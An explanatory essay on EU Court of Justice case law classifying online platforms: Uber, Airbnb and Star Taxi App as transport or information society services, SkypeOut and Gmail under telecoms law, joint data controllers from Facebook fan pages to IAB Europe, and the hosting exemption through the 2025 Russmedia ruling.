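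The definition of an information society service contains neither "overall service" nor "decisive influence". The Court added this test itself, much as it had added the active-role test for hosts. Under both tests, a company loses a favourable status by intervening too much, but the Uber test concerns influence over a physical service rather than over users' content.

### Uber France, Airbnb and Star Taxi App

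Uber France faced criminal proceedings in Lille over UberPop, its service with non-professional drivers. It argued that the French criminal law regulated an information society service and that France had not sent the draft to the Commission. According to the CJEU's *Member States may prohibit and punish, as a matter of criminal law* (2018), the Court regarded UberPop in France as "essentially identical" to the Spanish service, subject to the Lille court's own check. UberPop was therefore a transport service, and France did not have to notify the Commission.

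Airbnb made a similar argument in Paris and won. AHTOP, an association for professional tourism and accommodation, had complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without the professional licence that France's Hoguet Law requires. AHTOP argued that Airbnb provided accommodation services or, failing that, that its platform was an integral part of an overall accommodation service (Van Acker, 2020, *C-390/18*).

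The CJEU's *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent's professional licence* (2019) gives the Court's reasons for rejecting this. Airbnb essentially provides a tool for presenting and finding accommodation, which leads to future rental agreements. It is not indispensable, since hosts and guests have other ways to find each other, some of them long-standing. Nothing in the case file showed that Airbnb set or capped rents. The Court treated the listing template, liability insurance, payment services and rent-estimating tool that Airbnb offered hosts as ancillary. The law firm Garrigues explains that the optional estimating tool did not count as price control because the host still chose the price, and that photography and ratings did not affect Airbnb's status either.

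Since Airbnb was an information society service based in Ireland, France should have notified the Commission before applying the Hoguet Law to it. France had not, and the Court held that this was not excused by the law being older than the directive. Airbnb could rely on the failure to notify against both the prosecution and AHTOP's claim for damages. Van Acker points out that nobody asked the Court whether Airbnb was an estate agent, which is a question of French law, so it might have been one and still not needed a licence.

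The third company, Star Taxi App, ran an app in Bucharest that showed passengers a list of available taxi drivers. On 19 December 2017, the day before the Uber judgment, the city council extended its authorisation requirement for taxi dispatchers to apps, and the company was later fined 4,500 lei (about €929). According to the CJEU's *A service that puts taxi passengers directly in touch with taxi drivers* (2020), passengers chose a driver from the list and paid the driver directly, while drivers paid the company a monthly subscription. The Court held that the app was an information society service. It did not matter that passengers used it for free, because the drivers paid. Courthouse News quotes the Court's explanation that the company did not organise "the general operation of the subsequent urban transport service".

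| | Uber (Spain and France) | Airbnb | Star Taxi App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Uber sets the fare, or at least the maximum | hosts set the rent | the company does not set the fare |
| Payment | Uber collects it and pays the driver a part | Airbnb offers a payment service | passengers pay drivers directly |
| Choice of suppliers | Uber selects drivers | Airbnb does not select hosts or homes | the company does not select drivers |
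| Control over quality | some, including exclusion | no decisive influence; ratings help guests choose | none |
| Market without the app | these drivers would not offer rides | hosts and guests have other channels | licensed taxis already existed |
| Classification | transport service | information society service | information society service |

Handling payments is evidently not enough to make a platform the provider of the underlying service, because Airbnb also handled them and the Court did not treat it as a provider of accommodation. The technology matters even less. Uber and Star Taxi App both used a smartphone app to connect passengers with drivers, but the Court classified them differently because of what each company controlled.

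Star Taxi App gained less from the classification than Airbnb did. It was a Romanian company operating in Romania, so the rule protecting services from other member states did not help it. Nor did the ban on prior authorisation, because Bucharest's scheme also covered telephone dispatchers and did not single out information society services. For the same reason, Romania did not have to send the draft rules to the Commission. Star Taxi App could still rely on the Services Directive, which would not have applied to a transport company. Under that directive, the Romanian court had to check whether the scheme was non-discriminatory, justified and no stricter than necessary. The Court added that requirements technologically unsuited to an app could not be justified.

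### Objections to "decisive influence"

Kalniņa's *How Airbnb Differs from Uber* describes concerns after the Uber judgment that the e-Commerce Directive would not protect other sharing-economy companies either. In Kalniņa's view, the Airbnb judgment resolved these concerns for Airbnb, and the main difference from Uber is that Airbnb does not set prices or select hosts and accommodation.

In his Airbnb opinion, which the CJEU (2019) published in April, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar found two criteria in the Uber judgment. The platform must offer a service with material content, such as transport, and it must exercise decisive influence over the conditions of that service. Recent developments in European Consumer Law (2019), a blog, remarked that these criteria may not seem logically connected, though it found later parts of the opinion more convincing. If the platform already provides the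 rides itself, it is strange to ask whether it also influences how they are provided. The criteria make sense together if influence is treated as evidence that the platform is the one offering the rides.

Nearly all the factors pointed the same way in each case. Uber set prices, selected drivers and created the supply, while Airbnb and Star Taxi App did none of these things. The judgments therefore do not show how to classify a platform when the factors conflict, for example if it caps prices but lets anyone join, or sets no prices but excludes suppliers who get poor ratings. Companies also cannot control one of the factors, whether their platform is indispensable, because that depends on what else the market offers. A company could also change category by changing its pricing policy, even if the law and its software stayed the same.

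The test gives companies some guidance, because a platform that leaves prices and the choice of suppliers to its users has a strong case for being treated as a digital service, and one that controls both has a weak case. For platforms in between, the outcome will depend on how national judges weigh the facts, and this may vary between countries. A fixed numerical threshold would be more predictable, but companies could arrange their business to stay just below it.

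### SkypeOut: responsibility for other companies' signals

The telecoms cases concerned the definition of an "electronic communications service" in the EU's Framework Directive of 2002. The definition covered services, normally provided for remuneration, that consisted "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" on electronic communications networks. It excluded services that provided content or exercised editorial control over it, and information society services that did not consist wholly or mainly in conveying signals.

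SkypeOut was a paid feature of Skype that let users call ordinary telephone numbers from a computer or smartphone. In 2011 the Belgian telecoms regulator first asked Skype to notify it of the service. Skype replied that it transmitted no signals itself and used international operators that did. In 2016 the regulator fined Skype €223,454. Skype challenged the fine in the Brussels Court of Appeal, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

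In *Skype v IBPT* (2019), the CJEU relied on *UPC DTH* (2014), an earlier judgment about satellite television. Under that judgment, a provider does not have to own the network, but it must be responsible to its customers for the transmission that gives them the service they subscribed to. Skype paid telephone operators under contract to complete SkypeOut calls and sold the calls to its users, who had no contract with the operators. Skype was therefore responsible to those users for the transmission, and SkypeOut was an electronic communications service.

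Skype's general terms stated that it accepted no responsibility for transmitting signals, but the Court gave this no weight, because the rules would lose all meaning if a contract clause could take a provider outside the directive. Here the argument from purpose succeeded because it stopped a company from choosing its own classification. Similarly, Uber's description of itself as an electronic intermediary did not decide its case. In both cases the Court looked at what the company did and what it was responsible for.

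The Court also treated SkypeOut as a service separate from the rest of Skype, since the two had different purposes and worked independently. It accepted that functions such as text messaging, screen sharing and file sharing were not electronic communications services. By contrast, it had treated Uber's app and the rides as a single service. Whether a regulator may classify one part of a product separately became important again in 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

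SkypeOut could be both an electronic communications service and an information society service. The telecoms definition allowed this overlap because it excluded only information society services that did not mainly convey signals. Uber, by contrast, could not be both an information society service and a transport service. According to Eubelius' *SkypeOut is subject to the Electronic Communications Act* (2019), Skype therefore had to meet all the Belgian act's obligations for SkypeOut, including those on security, access to emergency services and the telecoms ombudsman.

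### Gmail: where the purpose-based argument failed

Eight days later, the same five judges decided the Gmail case. In July 2012 Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had ordered Google to notify Gmail as a telecommunications service. Google challenged the order and lost in the administrative court in Cologne in 2015. According to the CJEU's *Google LLC contro Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2019), the Cologne court accepted that internet access providers, not Google, carried most of the signals, but thought a purely technical analysis was wrong. It reasoned that Google used the providers' transmission for its own purposes and contributed essential processing. It also held that what mattered to users was communicating with each other, and that features such as editing and storing messages had no importance of their own.

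This argument relied on the function of the service, and so on what telecoms law is meant to protect. The directive's objectives, which included consumer protection and technologically neutral regulation, gave it some support. So did recital 10, under which the directive covered "electronic mail conveyance services". The Italian version refers simply to email services, which supports the regulator's position more strongly.

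Google argued that it had no control, in law or in fact, over how messages travelled across the open internet. It also compared Gmail to other services that depend on transmission, such as online banking. The regulator's main argument was that a service qualified if it involved a transmission of signals, whoever carried it out. Google's comparison exposes a weakness in this argument, because almost everything online would then qualify.

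The Court agreed that Google conveyed signals, since Google had confirmed at the hearing that its mail servers sent data packets into the open internet and received them from it. But the question was whether Gmail consisted "wholly or mainly" in conveying signals. The senders' and recipients' internet access providers and the operators of the various networks essentially ensured the transmission and were responsible for it. Google's part in splitting up messages and finding their destinations was not enough "on the technical level" to meet the definition. Google also had its own network in Germany, which it might have to notify, but that did not make every service it offered online a telecoms service.

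The regulator lost because the legislature had put a technical criterion into the definition. A court can read a general word such as "controller" broadly to serve the law's purpose, and that reading still fits the text. To include Gmail, the Court would have had to treat conveying signals as unnecessary, or let the word "mainly" refer to what users value instead of what the service consists of. Either reading would also have left little of the exclusion for information society services. The Court quoted recital 10 in the legal background but did not return to it in its reasoning on Gmail, so it did not explain why the recital did not support the regulator's case.

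The difference between Skype and Google also depends on how each service reaches its users. SkypeOut needed contracts with telephone operators, which made Skype answerable for the calls. Gmail used the open internet, and Google had no such contracts. Bird & Bird's *The Gmail judgment of the Court of Justice* notes that the Court followed the European Commission's view and disagreed with the German regulator. The Court left the German judges to check whether anything else made Google responsible to its users. The German case ended in February 2020 with the result that Gmail was not an electronic communications service (Clifford Chance, 2020).

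The German court had also asked whether users' personal data or advertising income could count as "remuneration". The Court did not need to answer, but it is now considering a similar question about paying with data in the case over Facebook's claim to be free.

### The legislature changes the definition

The legislature replaced the definition in December 2018, six months before the two judgments, with *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the European Electronic Communications Code. The legislature was therefore responding to the underlying dispute and not to the Court. The old definition still governed both cases because they concerned earlier decisions. According to Stibbe's *The two sides of the ECS coin*, member states had until 21 December 2020 to write the new definition into national law.

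The Code lists "interpersonal communications services" as a separate kind of electronic communications service. Such a service must

1. normally be provided for remuneration,
2. enable a direct, interpersonal and interactive exchange of information,
3. connect a finite number of people, and
4. let the people who start or take part in the communication choose its recipients.

The exchange has to take place over electronic communications networks, but the provider no longer has to convey the signals or be responsible for them, so the category includes email and messaging. It excludes services in which communication is only a minor ancillary feature of something else. The DSA later adopted a similar exception for comments sections. The new definition describes what users can do with a service, as the Cologne court had tried to do by interpretation.

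The legislature kept the technical criterion. Services that consist wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals remain a separate category, such as transmission for broadcasting and for communication between machines. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019) pointed out that it was still unclear when an online service other than an interpersonal communications service might fall into this category because of its part in conveying signals. The Skype and Gmail judgments remain relevant to that question. The European Commission has since proposed a Digital Networks Act, a regulation that would replace the Code.

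The Code made Gmail an electronic communications service, but without the duty to notify that had started the dispute between Google and the German regulator in 2012. It regulates services that do not use telephone numbers more lightly, and it exempts them from the general authorisation under which regulators can require a notification.

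## 2018 to 2024: how far shared responsibility for personal data reaches

The disputes over Uber and Gmail were about what a single provider supplied. Data protection disputes often involve several parties and are about which of them is responsible. The definition of a controller allows for shared responsibility with the words "alone or jointly with others", which the Court had discussed only briefly in *Google Spain*. Between 2018 and 2024 it ruled on an education company, a religious community, a clothing shop, a public health body and an advertising association. None had much access to the data in question, but the Court considered each a joint controller, in most cases subject to national judges checking the facts.

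Joint controllers need a lawful ground for the processing and must tell people about it. The GDPR also requires them to agree openly on who is responsible for what, and people can exercise their rights against any of them. The first three cases arose under the 1995 directive, but the GDPR kept the directive's definition of a controller in substance, and the Court has applied the same reasoning to it.

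### The fan page and the preachers' notes

Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, advertised its courses on a Facebook fan page. According to the CJEU's *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), Facebook gave the company free anonymous statistics about visitors, on terms the company could not negotiate. Facebook collected the data with cookies that stayed on visitors' devices for two years, each with a unique code that Facebook could match to its registered users. In November 2011 the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein ordered the company to deactivate the page because neither the company nor Facebook had told visitors about this data collection. The company replied that it had no influence over Facebook's processing and that the authority should have acted against Facebook.

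The Court agreed that Facebook primarily determined the purposes and means of the processing, but held that the company running the fan page took part in determining them by setting parameters for the statistics. The company could ask for its audience's age, sex, occupation, interests and shopping habits, and for geographical data that showed where to make special offers. In asking for this information, it requested the processing of visitors' data.

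The Court added that merely using a social network does not make someone a joint controller. According to Mondaq, it also reasoned that the company gave Facebook the "opportunity" to place cookies on visitors' devices. This reason reaches further than the one about choosing an audience. Choosing an audience influences what Facebook does with the data, while opening a page only makes the processing possible, as almost anyone does who builds on someone else's service.

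Five weeks later, in *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the CJEU ruled on notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took while preaching from door to door. To help them remember for the next visit, preachers wrote down the names, addresses, beliefs and family circumstances of people they visited, without telling them. In 2013 the Finnish data protection supervisor prohibited this unless the preachers complied with data protection law. The religious community replied that it did not require the notes and did not know what they contained or who had taken them.

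The household exception did not apply, because preaching is directed at people outside the preacher's private circle. Under the test for control that the Court formulated and has used since, someone who "exerts influence over the processing of personal data, for his own purposes", and so takes part in determining its purposes and means, may be a controller. A controller does not need to have access to the data or give written instructions.

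The preachers decided what to write down and when. The community's influence came from organising and encouraging the preaching that produced the notes. It divided territory among preachers and kept records about them, and its congregations kept a list of people who wanted no more visits. The community knew in general terms that preachers took notes, and the notes served its aim of spreading its faith. SCL's *Door-to-door Preaching and Classification as a Data Controller* saw arguable support in the ruling for the "Oprah effect", in which everyone who touches data becomes a controller, although it found the Court's comments more nuanced.

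### Bobek's objection

Advocate General Michal Bobek took up this worry in December 2018, in his opinion on Fashion ID, the next case. He asked why an internet access provider, or even an electricity company, would not also be a joint controller if making processing possible was enough. He warned that making everyone responsible would leave nobody responsible in practice, because the party with real control could hide behind the others. He also doubted that the law could sensibly impose duties on people who could not carry them out.

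In Fashion ID, Advocate General Bobek proposed that judges examine each processing operation separately and ask whether the parties had determined its purposes and means together. A party would not be responsible for earlier or later operations that it did not help to determine. The Court of Justice adopted this limit in July 2019, citing his opinion.

### The Like button, one operation at a time

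The CJEU's *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* (2019) concerned a German online clothing shop, Fashion ID, that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. When someone opened the shop's page, their browser fetched the button from Facebook's server and sent Facebook their IP address and technical data about the browser, whether or not they clicked the button or had a Facebook account. A consumer association sued the shop in Düsseldorf. Fashion ID argued that it had no influence over what the browser sent or what Facebook did with it.

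The definition of processing covers "any operation or set of operations", so the Court could divide the chain of processing into separate operations. The first row below is an added illustration, since the case did not concern the shop's own records.

| Operation | Who determines why and how | What Fashion ID must do |
|---|---|---|
| The shop records a customer's order | Fashion ID | comply with all a controller's duties |
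| The button causes the browser to collect the visitor's data and send them to Facebook | Fashion ID and Facebook Ireland jointly | have its own lawful ground, inform the visitor, and obtain consent where the law requires it |
| Facebook stores the data and uses them for its own business | Facebook Ireland | nothing as a controller, though national law may make it liable on other grounds |

The Court found that Fashion ID helped determine the means of collecting and transmitting visitors' data because it had embedded Facebook's button knowing that it did this. Without the button the transmission would not have occurred, so Fashion ID had "decisive influence" over it. The Court had used the same phrase to describe Uber's influence over drivers' working conditions. Fashion ID and Facebook also determined the purposes jointly, because Fashion ID gained publicity when visitors clicked the button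 and Facebook gained data it could use commercially.

This answered a practical concern of the Düsseldorf judges. A shop does not know what Facebook will do with the data, so a duty to explain everything would in effect have banned embedded content. After the ruling, the shop has to tell visitors about the collection and transmission of their data, and get any necessary consent before the browser sends it. Visitors have to ask Facebook what happens to the data afterwards.

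The division is somewhat artificial. The Court found a shared purpose in an exchange of publicity for data, but the shop is not responsible as a controller for Facebook's later use of the data, which was the only reason Facebook valued them. The shop's purpose is also harder to identify for visitors who never clicked, since their data brought it no publicity. The Court treated the shop's responsibility as even greater for visitors without a Facebook account, because merely opening the page appeared to trigger the processing of their data.

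### An app that nobody bought and a standard for consent

In March 2020 Lithuania's health minister told the National Public Health Centre to acquire an IT system for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. According to the CJEU's *Case C-683/21* (2023), someone claiming to represent the centre emailed a company, ITSS, to say that the centre had chosen it to build an app. The centre's employees then sent emails about the questions the app should ask. The app was available from April to 26 May, and 3,802 people entered details such as their addresses and personal identification numbers. The privacy policy named both the centre and ITSS as controllers, but they never signed a contract, and the centre ended the procurement in June for lack of money.

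The data protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and ITSS €3,000. The centre argued that ITSS was the only controller, and ITSS argued that it was a processor acting on the centre's instructions.

Sitting as a Grand Chamber, the Court held that the centre had in principle helped determine the purposes and means of the processing. The app served the centre's task of managing the pandemic, and the centre had actively helped choose the questions and their wording. It did not matter that the centre had processed no data itself, had never acquired the app and had not authorised its release. The mention of the centre in the privacy policy was relevant only if the centre had agreed to it, at least implicitly, so a company cannot make someone else a controller just by naming them.

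The Court accepted that the centre could have avoided responsibility by expressly objecting before the app became public, because ITSS would then not have processed the data on its behalf. Silence was not enough, and the centre did not ask for its name to be removed until mid-May, more than a month after the release.

The judgment also settled what "jointly" requires. Each party must itself meet the definition of a controller. The parties may take a common decision or separate decisions that converge, provided the separate decisions complement each other and each has a "tangible impact" on the purposes and means of processing. Joint controllers have a duty to make an agreement, but they are joint controllers even without one. Otherwise two companies could avoid joint control by not writing anything down. Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, regards the judgment as the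 Grand Chamber's first on responsibility for personal data used by AI tools, although the judgment never mentions AI. Its reasoning does apply to organisations that specify a tool and leave others to build and run it.

IAB Europe, a Belgium-based association for the online advertising industry, was further from the data than the others. It ran the Transparency and Consent Framework, a set of rules and technical specifications for the pop-ups that ask visitors whether they accept targeted advertising. The framework turns each answer into a coded "TC String", which websites share with data brokers and advertising platforms. According to IAB Europe, the Belgian authority found in February 2022 that the string was personal data and that the association was a joint controller, both for processing the string and for what others later did on the basis of the recorded preferences.

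In *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (March 2024), the CJEU supported the second finding but not the third as it stood. It held that the association influenced the processing for its own purposes by setting the framework's rules, and that having no direct access to the data did not prevent joint control. But joint control does not automatically extend to later processing by websites and apps for targeted advertising. Freshfields notes that the association did not appear to be involved after preferences were recorded, for example in offering the advertisements, and that the national court had to confirm this. LexBlog's *EU Court of Justice confirms earlier case law on broad interpretation* (2024) traces this limit to the Fashion ID ruling.

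The Brussels Market Court applied the ruling in May 2025. It annulled the authority's decision on procedural grounds but left the €250,000 fine in place. It held that IAB Europe was a joint controller for the preferences recorded under its framework, but not for processing under the separate protocol for advertising auctions.

| Party | How it exerted influence | Its own purpose | What it lacked |
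|---|---|---|---|
| Wirtschaftsakademie | opened a fan page and set parameters for its statistics | promoting its courses | visitors' individual data |
| Jehovah's Witnesses community | organised and encouraged preaching | spreading its faith | access to most of the notes |
| Fashion ID | embedded the button | publicity for its clothes | access to the transmitted data |
| Lithuanian health centre | helped to specify the app's questions | managing the pandemic | a contract, the app, any processing of its own |
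| IAB Europe | set the rules for recording consent | supporting its members' advertising business | direct access to the data |

### Whether stage and degree answer the objection

The electricity company in Bobek's example would not share responsibility, because it sells power regardless of how its customers use it and has no say in which data they collect. Website operators are harder to exclude. The Düsseldorf judges observed that embedding any third-party content, which includes maps, videos and fonts, in principle causes some processing of personal data. In January 2022 a Munich court awarded a website visitor €100 because the site had loaded a font from Google's servers and so sent Google the visitor's IP address.

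In *Cobwebs of control* (2021), Michèle Finck argued that the GDPR presupposes a controller with the power to carry out its duties, whereas the Court's broad reading includes parties with little such power. Jiahong Chen, Lilian Edwards and colleagues warned in 2020 that, as joint control widened and the household exception narrowed, people who install smart devices at home might have to comply with rules written for organisations. After the IAB Europe judgment, Kristof Van Quathem, who had represented the association, said the Court had adopted an "expansive interpretation" (Privacy Laws & Business, *Court of Justice rules on IAB Europe’s role in real time bidding*).

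Since the fan page case, the Court has consistently held that joint responsibility is not necessarily equal. Parties may be involved at different stages and to different degrees, so judges must assess each party's level of responsibility in the circumstances. The stage matters most because, since Fashion ID, a party can avoid all responsibility for a specific operation by showing that it had no part in it. IAB Europe won its most important point in this way.

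How much responsibility each party bears is much less clear. The Court has not explained which duties become lighter for a party with little influence, or by how much. Regulators can consider the degree of responsibility when setting fines, because the GDPR lists it as a factor, and they can fine only intentional or negligent infringements. For damages, however, Article 82 of the GDPR makes each controller responsible for harm from the same processing liable for the entire amount, and that controller must then recover the others' shares from them. A small website could therefore have to pay first and pursue a much larger company afterwards.

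The fan page dispute also offers some evidence on whether shared responsibility lets the main party avoid its own. The German authority had acted against a local education company, although the Court held that it could also have acted against Facebook's German subsidiary without first calling on the Irish authority. An appeal court in Schleswig upheld the order against the company in November 2021, ten years after the authority issued it. Taking down one page changed little about Facebook's use of cookies. However, Facebook responded to the 2018 judgment within months by publishing terms that accepted primary responsibility for the statistics data. German authorities considered these terms inadequate, but Facebook had offered its business customers nothing similar before. Bobek's prediction therefore looks too pessimistic, at least where there are many smaller parties and the larger one needs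 their business.

### The Board's guidelines and rulings since 2024

The European Data Protection Board adopted the final version of its guidelines on controllers and processors in July 2021, between the Fashion ID and Lithuanian judgments. Under the guidelines, control is a matter of fact, so the parties cannot settle by contract who the controller is. Only a controller decides the "essential" means of processing, such as which data to process, about whom and for how long. A processor may make practical choices, such as which software to use, without becoming a controller.

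For converging decisions, the test in the guidelines is whether the processing would be impossible without both parties, so that their contributions are inextricably linked. In 2023 the Court described converging decisions in very similar language but left out this condition. It required only that the decisions complement each other and that each has a tangible impact, which is easier to meet. The guidelines are also stricter on a point that matters to ordinary businesses. Under them, a mutual commercial benefit does not by itself create joint control, and a company that is simply paid for its services is a processor. On that view ITSS had a good argument that it was a processor, since the Lithuanian court noted that the company was not meant to pursue any aim beyond payment.

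The GDPR also lets national law name the controller, in which case influence matters less. In February 2025, in *Amt der Tiroler Landesregierung*, the Court considered letters that an Austrian regional government office had sent to unvaccinated adults. It held that national law may name such an office as controller even if the office has no legal personality, as long as it can carry out a controller's duties and the law determines, at least implicitly, the extent of the processing. In December 2025 the Court applied joint control to an online marketplace in *Russmedia*, which mainly concerns the position of hosts.

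Germany's federal data protection commissioner ordered the government's press office to close its Facebook page, but the administrative court in Cologne annulled the order in July 2025. The court held that the press office was not a joint controller with Meta, Facebook's owner, because running the page was too loosely connected with Meta's use of cookies, which Meta could also place when people visited its other pages. It gave little weight to the "opportunity" that had counted against Wirtschaftsakademie and required a real contribution to the processing. The commissioner announced an appeal.

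## 2021 to 2025: the hosting exemption is clarified, rewritten and then limited

Few of the joint controllers in the fan page and Like button cases held the data they were responsible for. A platform that publishes its users' posts stores them on its own servers, and its usual defence is the hosting exemption. After *L'Oréal v eBay*, it was still unclear whether a site loses the exemption by ranking and recommending uploads, and whether the exemption applies to claims under data protection law.

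### YouTube and Cyando: what a platform has to know

The music producer Frank Peterson sued YouTube and Google over recordings that users had posted in 2008. The publisher Elsevier sued Cyando, whose file-hosting service, Uploaded, held copies of Elsevier's works. Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred both disputes to the CJEU, whose Grand Chamber ruled on them together in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021). The court applied the copyright rules that preceded the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which created a separate liability regime for large content-sharing sites.

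The Court first asked whether the platforms themselves infringed copyright. According to the headnote in IPPT (2021), an operator does not infringe merely because it knows in general terms that users share protected works illegally, and its profit motive is not decisive. It can infringe if it does not act quickly after a rightholder warns it.

The Court repeated that an operator loses the hosting exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of uploads or control over them. It also explained that knowledge requires the illegality to be "specifically established or readily identifiable", as Elawnora's *CJEU rules on platform liability under copyright law, safe harbours, and injunctions* (2021) reports. An operator that knows only that some of its users break the law therefore keeps the exemption. A notice about a particular upload gives the operator the required knowledge if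 it contains enough information for the operator to see, without a detailed legal examination, that the upload is illegal.

The Court also considered features that almost every large site has, and held that using software to search uploads for infringements does not make the operator's role active. Otherwise, companies would lose protection by looking for illegal content. Automatic indexing, a search function and recommendations based on users' profiles or preferences are not enough to prove that an operator has specific knowledge of illegal uploads. The Court was discussing what an operator knows, so this does not clear recommendation systems in general. Whether an operator controls an upload by deciding who sees it is a separate question, which the Court returned to in 2026.

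### What the Digital Services Act kept and added

In 2022 the legislature moved the liability rules into the DSA. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) matches Articles 12 to 15 of the e-Commerce Directive with Articles 4 to 6 and 8 of the DSA. Much of the wording is the same, and several additions codify the Court's case law.

| Subject | e-Commerce Directive | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting exemption | Article 14 | Article 6, in nearly the same words, with an exception in consumer law for marketplaces that make a trader's offer look like their own |
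| Active role | no express rule; the Court developed the test | recital 18 contains the test |
| Knowledge | actual knowledge, or awareness of facts that make illegality apparent | same rule; recital 22 repeats what the Court held on indexing, search and recommendations |
| Voluntary investigations | no rule | Article 7 protects them |
| General monitoring | Article 15 forbids member states to require it | Article 8 forbids it without limiting the ban to member states |
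| Data protection | the directive "shall not apply" to questions that data protection law covers | the DSA is "without prejudice" to the GDPR |

Checking uploads can give a platform the knowledge that removes the exemption, so it may be safer not to check. Article 7 responds to this problem. Under it, a provider does not lose the exemption "solely" because it investigates in good faith and diligently, or takes steps to comply with the law. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who directs platform regulation research at Stanford Law School, doubts that this is enough. She argues in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts* (2026) that a claimant can say the checks were not diligent, or that they are only one of several reasons to deny protection.

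The exception for a minor and purely ancillary feature does not affect liability. A newspaper that stores comments at its readers' request is still a host for those comments, so it can rely on the exemption and must provide a way to report illegal ones. It avoids only the additional duties of platforms, such as those on complaints and the design of recommendation systems. Although the legislature itself set the dividing line for this one kind of hybrid service, judges still have to separate a company's activities case by case when applying the exemption, as Advocate General Jääskinen had recommended for eBay.

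### The false advertisement on Publi24

The CJEU's *Data protection* (2025) describes an advertisement that an unidentified person placed on 1 August 2018 on Publi24, a Romanian classified advertising site owned by Russmedia Digital. The advertisement stated that a woman was offering sexual services, and it included her telephone number and photographs of her, which the advertiser had used without her consent. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but by then it had appeared on other websites, where it stayed online.

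The woman sued, relying on data protection law and her rights to her image, honour, reputation and privacy. The court of first instance in Cluj-Napoca ordered Russmedia to pay her €7,000. The Specialised Court of Cluj reversed this because it considered Russmedia a mere host, not liable for users' content. She appealed, and in 2023 the Court of Appeal of Cluj asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required of such a marketplace and whether the hosting exemption could release it from those duties.

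Under the e-Commerce Directive alone, Russmedia had a strong defence, because it had no sign that the advertisement was illegal until the woman complained, and it then reacted quickly. The difficulty was the copies on other sites. Keller's *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (2026) records a dispute at the hearing over whether Publi24 passed advertisements on to other sites or those sites copied them on their own initiative. She adds that Russmedia did not file a brief in Luxembourg.

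### The Advocate General's solution

According to Euronews (2025), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed in February 2025 that Russmedia be treated as a controller of its registered advertisers' data, which meant it had to verify their identity. He proposed treating it as only a processor of the personal data inside the advertisements. It would therefore not have to check the advertisements systematically before publication, though it would need technical and organisational measures to protect the data in them. He also thought Russmedia could rely on the hosting exemption for the content of the advertisements, provided that its role stayed neutral and purely technical.

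This would have let both laws apply to Publi24 with little conflict. A host that only stores what its users write looks much like a processor, which handles data on someone else's behalf. The woman might still have had a claim if Russmedia had failed to identify the advertiser or to protect the data, but not simply because the advertisement was unlawful.

Szpunar also considered the site's terms of use, which gave Russmedia extensive rights over advertisements. Michael FitzGerald explains in *Judicial De-Simplification* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that Szpunar thought judges should look at what a provider does and ignore terms that it does not apply in practice. The Commission had told the Court that such terms were not unusual.

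### Why the marketplace was a controller

The Grand Chamber rejected this solution on 2 December 2025. It held that Russmedia and the anonymous advertiser were joint controllers of the data in the advertisement. It started from the test in its Jehovah's Witnesses judgment, which asks whether someone influences the processing for their own purposes.

To decide whether Russmedia helped determine the purposes of the data processing, the judges relied mainly on its terms of use. Russmedia had reserved the right to copy, distribute, modify and translate content, to transfer it to partners, and to remove it without any valid reason. The judges inferred that the company published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, not only to serve the advertiser.

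For the means, they gave several reasons. The advertisement reached the public only because Russmedia made the marketplace available, and the option to advertise anonymously made it easier to publish someone's data without consent. The law firm Matheson lists the other factors that count in the Court's reasoning:

- setting the parameters for disseminating advertisements according to their likely audience,
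- determining their presentation and how long they stay up,
- determining the headings under which they appear, and
- organising the classification on which their dissemination depends.

An operator that does these things has decisive influence over the publication, even though the advertiser wrote the text. The Court had earlier used the phrase "decisive influence" about the shop with the Like button.

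The reasoning about purposes is weaker. FitzGerald points out that the European Data Protection Board's guidelines also make control depend on facts, but nobody had shown that Russmedia had used its rights to pass this advertisement on. Keller finds ordinary reasons for most of the terms, since a site needs permission to copy, publish and reformat what users upload. Without the terms, the reasoning rests only on Russmedia running the site to make money, which is true of nearly every platform.

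### What the operator has to check

The Court derived the marketplace's duties from the GDPR's general rules on responsibility and security and from its special protection for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sex life. A false claim about someone's sex life is also sensitive data. The operator has to do the following:

1. Before publication, identify advertisements that contain sensitive data.
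2. Establish who the advertiser is, and whether the sensitive data are about that person.
3. If they are about someone else, check whether that person has given explicit consent, or whether another of the GDPR's exceptions applies.
4. Refuse to publish the advertisement if neither is the case.
5. Take technical and organisational measures to prevent other websites from copying and unlawfully publishing advertisements with sensitive data.

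The duty to identify advertisers follows partly from joint control. In the Court's view, joint controllers cannot be anonymous to each other, and people whose data they process are entitled to know who the controllers are. Keller calls this reasoning somewhat circular, because the Court treated Russmedia as a controller partly because it allowed anonymous advertising.

The appropriate measures depend on the nature and context of the processing and on how likely and serious the risks are. The Court did not prescribe specific software or staffing. It gave weight to the fact that Russmedia knew, or ought to have known, that users might publish other people's sensitive data. A recipe site might therefore need fewer checks, but its operator has to make that assessment itself and can get it wrong.

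### When two laws classify one company differently

Russmedia's second defence was that it was also a host. The e-Commerce Directive excludes questions covered by data protection law, while the GDPR applies "without prejudice" to the directive, and in particular to its liability rules for intermediaries. Each law therefore seems to give the other priority. Szpunar remarked that readers could draw various conclusions from these clauses.

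The Court read the clauses together and concluded that the directive's liability rules "cannot interfere with the regime" of the GDPR. Russmedia could not use the exemption to avoid its duties as a controller, and responding quickly to the woman's complaint did not fulfil them. The Court did not have to decide whether Publi24 had played an active role, because even a neutral host could not have used the exemption to avoid those duties.

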